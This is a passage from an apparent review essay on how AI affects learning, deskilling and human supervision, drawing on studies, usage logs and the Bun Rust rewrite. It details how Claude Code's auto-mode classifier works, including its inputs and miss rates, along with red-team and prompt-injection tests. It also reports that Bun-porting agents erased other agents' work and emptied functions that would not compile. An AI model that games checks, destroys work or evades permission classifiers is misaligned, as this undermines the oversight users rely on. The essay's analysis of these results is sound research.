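| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
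| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who delegated everything to AI and people who asked about the code afterward worked in almost the same way until the code was finished. Those who asked about the code took about four and a half minutes longer and scored 86%, compared with 39% for those who delegated everything. However, the 86% comes from only two people.

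The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked better questions may have been better programmers who would have scored well anyway. Fan argues that the whole field has this problem, because researchers have randomly assigned tools but not how much of the thinking people do while using them. A more direct test would give one group an assistant that writes code and another an assistant that only explains.

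People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it, so typing alone doesn't seem to teach much.

The quiz came soon after the task, and the participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. They also used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They reason that people have to reread the task and think about it to write a good question, and that they need to ask an agent fewer questions.

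In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. They then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Without that check, secret AI use in the comparison group can make the two groups look more alike than they should.

### When practice with AI improves later work

Some trials have found the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let some students use an AI assistant while they studied and then tested all of them without it. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, a large effect for an educational experiment, where the median is about 0.10. A study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so AI added about a quarter to what students normally learned.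 A smaller gain from AI remained a week later.

Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of the initial gain may not reflect learning. According to Fan, the gains came mostly from students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Students who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

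Fan also describes a 968-person trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and gave guidance. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most measures. They did the communicating themselves, so they had no finished answer to copy.

Other trials in Fan's review found a loss or no difference:

- Liu and colleagues (2026), in trials with 1,222 people in total, found that AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.
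- Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. With 117 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

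Learning may depend on which part of the work the person still does, which would explain much of this disagreement. People tended to learn more when they attempted the task themselves or asked for explanations, and less when they collected answers. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation, but not yet an established one.

Most of these trials were short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a protocol in which people practise checking claims with or without AI and later check new ones alone, but a one-week test of this kind can't establish effects that last for months. An extra unaided test halfway through is itself practice, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of AI practice should randomly choose who takes it. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) covers seven weeks of practice with an AI agent that makes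 learners attempt questions first and withholds direct solutions. Everyone in that study starts with the agent, so it can't show how much people would have learned without one.

The evidence over several years is observational. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues analysed records from an online mathematics platform from 2020 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They later did worse on the same material in supervised tests without AI, while their unsupervised results improved. The platform chose some of the test questions at random, so its selection of questions can't explain the drop. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute the drop to AI, but they infer AI use from students' behaviour, and the pandemic also disrupted schooling in those years. FutureEd describes the study as a working paper that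 has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Whether endoscopists lose a skill they had

The students and programmers were learning something new, but the 19 doctors studied in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

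Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval: 1.6 to 10.5).

As with any before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same months could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for recorded differences, and the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing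 the instrument, which could affect how many adenomas they found.

Workload is another possible cause, since doctors with fuller schedules may be more tired or have less time to look. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when the AI-assisted ones are included. The real increase may have been larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced.

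The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% for examinations with AI, below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection by about eight points on average, so something other than lost skill, such as busier doctors or healthier patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. But lost skill could also have lowered the AI-assisted rate, so the figure doesn't rule out deskilling. A better study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first and compare them with centres still waiting for it.

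Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. Most of that remaining gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, since several doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in skill.

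The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors switched back and forth between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so any loss may have involved smaller growths that the Norwegian measure partly misses. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of time, because its phases always came in the same order.

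Other studies are similarly limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) links training with AI to better independent colonoscopies later, but it compared only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

### Failing to learn, forgetting and changing skills

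People who never learn a skill need different help from people who lose one. Most of the programmers who delegated the work to AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment probably never understood Trio, so they would need practice solving the problems themselves rather than a refresher course. An endoscopist who has become less attentive once had the skill and may recover it through regular work without AI, which is one of Bainbridge's remedies for operators of automated plants.

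People who work with AI may also get worse at doing a task alone but better at directing AI, for example at stating the limits of a job clearly or knowing which parts to delegate. A test taken without AI doesn't measure that improvement. To measure it, researchers would also have to test both groups with AI and include cases where the AI is wrong.

Suppose one analyst practises alone and then scores 70 without AI and 80 with it, while another practises with AI and scores 50 and 90. A firm whose staff always have AI might reasonably prefer the second analyst. But if she scores 90 mostly by accepting the AI's correct answers, and misses most of its wrong ones, the firm might want the first analyst for a high-stakes task. Neither the school trial nor Shen and Tamkin's tested people with AI after practice, so they show a loss of unaided ability but not whether people became better at working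 with AI.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can quickly fix a syntax error by asking an AI. As Fan recounts, earlier technologies also took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that machines couldn't do. On this view, scoring lower without AI is no more worrying than being slower at long division when you own a calculator.

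The reply is that people still have to check the AI's work. A programmer can't easily find a fault in code she doesn't understand, and Shen and Tamkin measured the biggest loss in debugging. Learners can also delegate much of the harder thinking now, so schools may have fewer advanced skills to teach instead. This reply is strongest when the AI makes mistakes that automated checks miss. If software can reliably check the result, a person may need to understand only what the check covers and what it leaves out. Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge that seems useful for oversight, but they didn't have participants supervise an AI afterward, so we don't know how much worse the AI group would have been at catching the AI's errors.

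### A junior analyst builds a financial model

Suppose a chain of gyms wants a loan, and the bank asks a junior analyst to build a spreadsheet that forecasts whether the chain can repay it. Most members pay for the whole year in January, so the chain has plenty of cash in February but runs short by November.

If she delegates the job, an agent might build the spreadsheet in 20 minutes and spread the membership fees evenly over 12 months. The annual total is right, every column adds up, and the chain seems able to make each payment. She spends 40 minutes checking the formulas but misses the error in the timing of the fees, because she has never had to work out when the money arrives. She ends up giving the bank a bad forecast, having learned only how to check the arithmetic.

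If they work jointly, she asks the agent to build one sheet at a time and explain each one, which takes three hours. When she reaches the membership fees, she may ask why the formula divides them by 12, and the explanation could lead her to the mistake. If she doesn't ask and only says "continue" after each sheet, she is delegating in small pieces and will probably learn little more than if she had handed over the whole job.

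In the third arrangement, she spends four hours building a rough version herself, then spends an hour on criticism from the AI, which she has told not to fix anything. She may well spread the fees evenly too. The AI points out that her November balance is much higher than in last year's bank statements, and she has to find out why. She now has a reason to check the timing of payments in every later model, including those an agent builds for her.

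Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) in which students who received specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect. A specific comment such as "Compare November with the bank statements" is therefore likely to be more useful to a beginner than a vague one such as "think about your assumptions". However, the trial counted revisions, which may not reflect learning.

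Attempting the model first takes four hours longer than delegating it. If what she learns saves a senior colleague half an hour of corrections on each later model, the bank recovers the time after eight models, or sooner if it avoids a bad loan. Nobody has compared these three arrangements for financial models, so the bank would have to test the benefit itself. For example, her manager could give her a small model with a payment-timing error a month later and see whether she finds it without AI.

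When the bank needs the forecast the same evening, the agent should probably build it and a senior colleague should check it. The analyst can rebuild the cash sheet herself the following week, when a mistake won't affect the loan.

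## Records of how people supervise AI, and surveys of what they want

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of how much of the work people choose to give the AI, whereas in an experiment researchers make that choice. Logs cover far more people than an experiment and don't depend on their memory. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether another choice would have worked better. They also can't show what people wanted, so researchers run surveys and interviews as well.

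### How much programmers leave to an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by customers' own agents through Anthropic's programming interface. These calls cover more kinds of work than the Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic can't link one call to the next.

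A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suspects this is because the number of users doubled, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

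As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full auto-approval more and also interrupt the agent more often. By default at the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

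The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, so a user who stops approving each step can interrupt more often without supervising more closely. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns, but the log doesn't record how often it was wrong in the rest.

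Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for a password or other access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Anthropic sees the increase on complex tasks as a sign that the model can partly judge its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments. Some stops don't require that judgement, since an agent can't continue without a password it needs.

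In the customers' agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One possible reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Another is that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Claude classified each call from its context. Anthropic checked by hand and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits.

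Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but the chance of encountering one is much higher over a whole task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. The actual share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain tasks. The sample also favours reversible work. Nearly half of it was software engineering, and a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times contributes far more actions than an agent that sends one email to a customer.

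### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, with its own logs, where the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

As Anthropic warns, the five-hour figure measures a person's working time, while the 42-minute figure measures the agent's. This difference could explain the whole gap. An agent working at seven times a person's speed, which is plausible given METR's timings, would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for handing over work. At an 80% success rate, METR's original horizon for this model was tasks that take a person 27 minutes, which the agent would finish in only about four minutes at the same speed.

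The short median turn doesn't settle the question either. If an agent finishes a small job in 45 seconds, nobody has restricted it.

Anthropic's second argument is that long turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model release, which it takes to mean that existing models could already have run for longer. Steady growth does suggest that something besides the model was changing, but that could have been the product or the mix of users. Anthropic itself gives explanations of this kind for the decline after mid-January.

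The best evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, because it includes results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff therefore intervened less without an obvious loss of quality. But the models and the product also improved during those months, so staff may only have been adjusting to a more capable tool. Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the doubling applies only to the hardest category. Anthropic's staff also have unusual practice with the tool; in a separate survey by Anthropic, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work.

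People may well restrict agents more than they need to on software tasks that a test suite can check. The logs don't establish this for other work, where a person who stops an agent early may be right. A direct test would let the agents of randomly chosen users run longer and compare their finished work with that of other users, including faults found later.

### From step approval to an automatic classifier

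Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users weren't reading the prompts, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless.

Other records make inattention a more likely explanation. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object to larger decisions. Many had also stopped answering individual prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

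Anthropic measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The result is far below the 80% assumed earlier for an attentive reviewer and strong evidence for the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

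The testers were probably less careful than people are with their own projects. They worked in an environment built for the study, knew that someone was evaluating them and had little to lose. Part of the drop over a session may also come from a change in who was answering, since people who click without reading get through prompts faster and may make up more of the group that reaches the fiftieth prompt.

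Anthropic's response was to have a model do the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March, and on 14 August the new mode became the default for individual and team plans. It treats actions differently according to the harm they can do:

- Reading and searching files go ahead at once, because they change nothing.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them and restore an earlier version.
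- Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier before they run.

The classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent tries to delete the copies on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

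When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Until then, the user doesn't approve ordinary steps, so this is supervision with escalation, provided she is still watching.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

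The published error rates show what Anthropic gave up to avoid interruptions. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage then reasons about them and releases those it classifies as safe.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

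In a run of 500 actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 42, while both stages together would wrongly block two. But the two stages together also miss more of the dangerous actions than the fast filter does. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission, such as earlier approval of a similar action. A user who reads the prompt has an advantage because she knows what she meant. Anthropic therefore calls auto mode an improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

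Anthropic then had the safety company Apollo Research attack the system and strengthened it against the attacks that worked. On these artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

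That comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the risk of the work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share with serious harm will fall even if the number of serious incidents doesn't. Self-selection also weakens another Anthropic figure, that auto mode users at companies that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests.

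The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

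Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package presented as a routine part of setting up a project. The test also provides little evidence of how well auto mode would protect an agent that had been fooled, because even with the checks off, only 0.09% of the attacks on Claude models succeeded on average. The models themselves provided nearly all of the measured protection.

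Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm. That protects the user even when both the user and the classifier misjudge an action. But Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability and that many tasks need network access.

For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. The testers' results suggest that the automatic check should handle routine prompts and leave people a few important decisions, because approval from someone who has already clicked through 50 routine prompts provides little assurance. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that plan approval is a good choice for one of those decisions, although some users may have rejected a sound plan because they preferred another.

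### A quarter of a million chatbot conversations

Most people who use AI at work don't program, and many use a chatbot rather than an agent. Shao and colleagues examined stakes and human agency in 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai chatbot, held between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and included none from Anthropic's agent products. A model assigned all the labels. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the researchers only totals and summaries for groups of conversations, so they couldn't check the labels against the conversations.

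About 37% of all conversations with the chatbot were rated consequential or high stakes. Another 34% had no task whose stakes the model could rate. Among conversations that did have such a task, 44% were consequential and 12% were high stakes.

The person led in 72% of conversations, and the AI did most or all of the work in 18%. The AI did the most when producing documents. It worked alone or with minimal input in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53% of those about converting file formats, compared with 5% of those about personal medical guidance. The 72% figure is high partly because a conversation counted as led by the person when the AI "requires human input" to complete the task, and a chatbot can't examine a user's symptoms or her broken printer.

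The share of users who significantly adapted the AI's output rose with the stakes, from 46% for ephemeral tasks to 49% for operational ones and 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones. The share who used the output unchanged fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. The share who asked for explanations rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones.

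From this, Shao and colleagues suggest in their results that people examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it, but they warn in their conclusion that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The kind of task could also explain the change. Legal and financial guidance has the largest share of high-stakes conversations, and someone who asks whether to sign a lease gets advice, which she can question but has little reason to rewrite. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones (12.4 turns compared with 6.5), which doesn't suggest that people accepted answers without thought. To separate the effect of the stakes from that of the kind of task, researchers would have to compare the same kind of task at different stakes.

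The researchers assessed teaching only in the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn. The AI taught something in 67% of these, or about 47% of all conversations. These figures measure what the AI did, while the experiments on learning found that results depend on what the person does. In the 19 countries with enough data, the AI taught at similar rates, but users asked for explanations more often in countries that scored higher on an index of readiness for AI.

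Shao and colleagues found friction, which they define as anything that slows the user's progress toward a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. The AI alone caused 39% of it, through limited ability or invented facts, and the user alone caused 19%, mostly by making vague requests. Both contributed to the other 42%, for example when a vague request led the AI to guess wrong.

Users tried to fix the problem themselves in 79% of these conversations. Challenging the AI's reasoning led to progress 82% of the time, while rewording the request worked less well. An agent working alone would have had to notice such problems without the user's help.

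### Comparing the records, and what they leave out

At first sight, the two sets of records agree about people's involvement and disagree about stakes.

| | Anthropic's agent records | Shao and colleagues' chatbot records |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Turns and sessions in Claude Code; single actions by customers' agents | Whole conversations |
| People's involvement | A person in the loop for 73% of customers' agents' actions | The person leads in 72% of conversations |
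| Stakes | 0.8% of actions irreversible | 56% of tasks consequential or high stakes |
| Who assigned the labels | Claude | Claude |

The 73% and 72% figures are close only by coincidence. An agent's action can count as having a person in the loop even if she only clicked "approve", while the chatbot figure measures who directs the work. The findings about stakes also disagree less than they seem to, because one counts tasks and the other counts actions. In the supplier contract, the agent might take 50 actions, and only sending the email would be irreversible, yet the whole task is consequential. An organisation deciding where to place checkpoints needs the share of serious tasks to see how much of its work requires one, and the share of irreversible actions to see how few checkpoints might be enough.

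Labels from a model add an error that a larger sample can't remove. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement in agents' actions. If Claude does the same with conversations, the person leads in fewer than 72% of them.

How a study defines augmentation can matter even more. Shao and colleagues count any task with at least an equal human share as augmentation, which would cover about 82% of the chatbot conversations. Anthropic's analyses of Claude.ai use different categories. One found a nearly even split between augmentation and automation, according to The Decoder. A later one found that automation had been ahead and that augmentation overtook it again by November 2025. People's habits probably didn't change enough to explain the gap between half and 82%.

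People's own descriptions differ from the logs as well. Anthropic (2025) used an interviewing tool to ask 1,250 professionals how they work with AI, and The Decoder reports that 65% described it as augmentation. They may be overstating their own role, but the logs also leave out work done after the chat ends. For example, a lawyer might ask for a letter in one message, then spend an hour rewriting it in her word processor. The log would show automation and direct use, but she would be right to call it joint work.

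Agent records have the same gap. A customer's staff may use another program to review everything an agent produces, so the logs can make supervision look weaker than it is. They can also make it look stronger, because they show the same click whether the person spent a minute on the command or never looked at it. A company could combine planted errors with records of faults found later to see whether the approvals prevented any faults.

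### What workers say they want

Logs also leave out people who don't use AI, or whose employers don't let them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers first gave a spoken interview about how they work and what they expected from AI, then rated tasks from their own jobs. The survey covered 844 tasks, and 52 AI experts rated agents' ability to do them.

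The workers wanted automation for 46.1% of the tasks, meaning that their average rating was above 3 on a five-point scale. Most averages were close to the middle, with only 7% of tasks at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on. In arts, design and media, they wanted automation for only 17% of tasks, and several said they would accept help with organising their work but not with creating it.

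Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. Some of the disappointment with agents could come from these last tasks, where people may expect an agent to manage alone and find that it can't.

Workers answered a question about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so these figures measure perceived need, although they are usually taken as preferences. A worker who chose equal partnership might have been happy to hand over the whole task if she had believed an agent could do it. Among workers who expressed a worry, the most common was lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, at 45%, ahead of losing their jobs, at 23%. Some of the resistance could therefore fade as agents improve,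 though workers will probably still want to keep creative work.

The survey is also old for this subject. Few of the workers can have used a capable agent by early 2025, and the experts rated the systems of that time. Agents have improved a lot since then, so experts would probably now think less human involvement is necessary, which would widen the gap if workers' views stayed the same.

The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, so use per worker would be a fairer comparison. Still, the low share is a reason not to treat logs that include so many programmers as a guide to what other workers would choose.

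### Why people keep using AI that makes mistakes

Interviews can explain the choices people report in surveys. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, most of them from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic, had participants record their AI use, then visited them at home or work for interviews of about two hours.

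Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to shape one's life and surroundings. The Human Agency Scale uses the word for a person's share in a task, so someone can do less of a task and still feel more agency in the first sense. A flight attendant in Germany, for instance, credited AI with helping her become a DJ. Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable at finishing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions or dealing with other people.

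These gains mattered more to them than errors did. An American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student also kept using a chatbot that had invented a figure in some investment advice, saying it "isn't supposed to be reliable."

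In the Claude Code records, users auto-approve more as they gain experience. Anthropic describes this as a gradual accumulation of trust, which would be reassuring if people based that trust on good results. The interviews suggest that people may also delegate more because the tool makes them feel capable, without becoming any surer that it is right. If programmers behave in the same way, more auto-approval is poor evidence that an agent's results justify it.

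The sample can't show how common this attitude is because Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. The participants also mostly used chatbots, before agents were widespread, and a failed presentation is easier to forgive than an agent deleting a database.

People's self-confidence affected how they dealt with failure. One salesman switched to another chatbot as soon as the first got stuck. A woman who doubted her own writing kept revising a work email with ChatGPT, blamed herself for the lost time and came to believe that whatever it produced was better than her own work. Reviewers who doubt their own work, as many trainees do, would probably be the least likely to overrule an agent. An employer who has a trainee approve an agent's work may therefore need to give her a way to check it that doesn't depend on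 her confidence, such as last year's bank statements or a colleague to ask.

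## Reports of AI systems left to run for hours or days

Half of the turns in Anthropic's coding logs ended within about 45 seconds, so those logs contain little about agents that run overnight. Most of what outsiders know about such runs comes from case reports that each describe a single project in detail.

A single case report can prove that something is possible or show step by step how a failure happened, but it can't show how often either occurs. Even if a team promised beforehand to publish the result of its only attempt at a project, a success would rule out only true success rates below about 5%, because a first attempt would rarely work at those rates. Most teams make no such promise. They write about successes and spectacular failures, but not about projects that an agent half finished and everyone then dropped.

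### Translating Bun into another programming language

One of the best-documented cases is the rewriting of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the new code. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. Anthropic benefits from a favorable account, but Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check much of what he reports.

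Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers must specify when the program releases each piece of memory. Bun sometimes released memory too early, twice or never, which made it crash or use more and more memory. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects most code that would release memory too early or twice, and Rust automates much of the cleanup. Sumner wanted Bun rewritten in Rust with its structure and behaviour unchanged. This goal was unusually clear because an agent could look at the old code to see what the new code should do.

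He divided the work into about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave one kind of job to many copies of Claude. Typically one copy wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw none of the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then determined how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory and recorded the results in a second document. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

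The full translation went wrong within two minutes. Agents sharing one copy of the project ran commands that set aside or erased unfinished work, including each other's. He changed the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands, and later split the agents across four copies to speed them up. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of it worked yet.

Next, the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents emptied functions that wouldn't compile, or wrote long comments to justify a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

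The agents then got the program to start, got its separate commands to run, and worked through its tests. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes, and asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still crashed several times. Once the tests moved to Bun's shared test system, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the new code into the main version.

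He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, so they did not run autonomously the whole time. When he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it, so that one correction applied to all the later work. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the longest unattended stretch in either account, when agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The project combined supervision by day with autonomous runs at night, and had a checkpoint before the merge.

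### What the tests caught and what they missed

Bun's tests work on the program from outside, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. He needed them because the port added just over a million lines in 11 days, an average of 64 a minute around the clock, which was more than anyone could have read. He compared a lot of the old and new code by eye but relied mainly on the tests and the AI reviewers.

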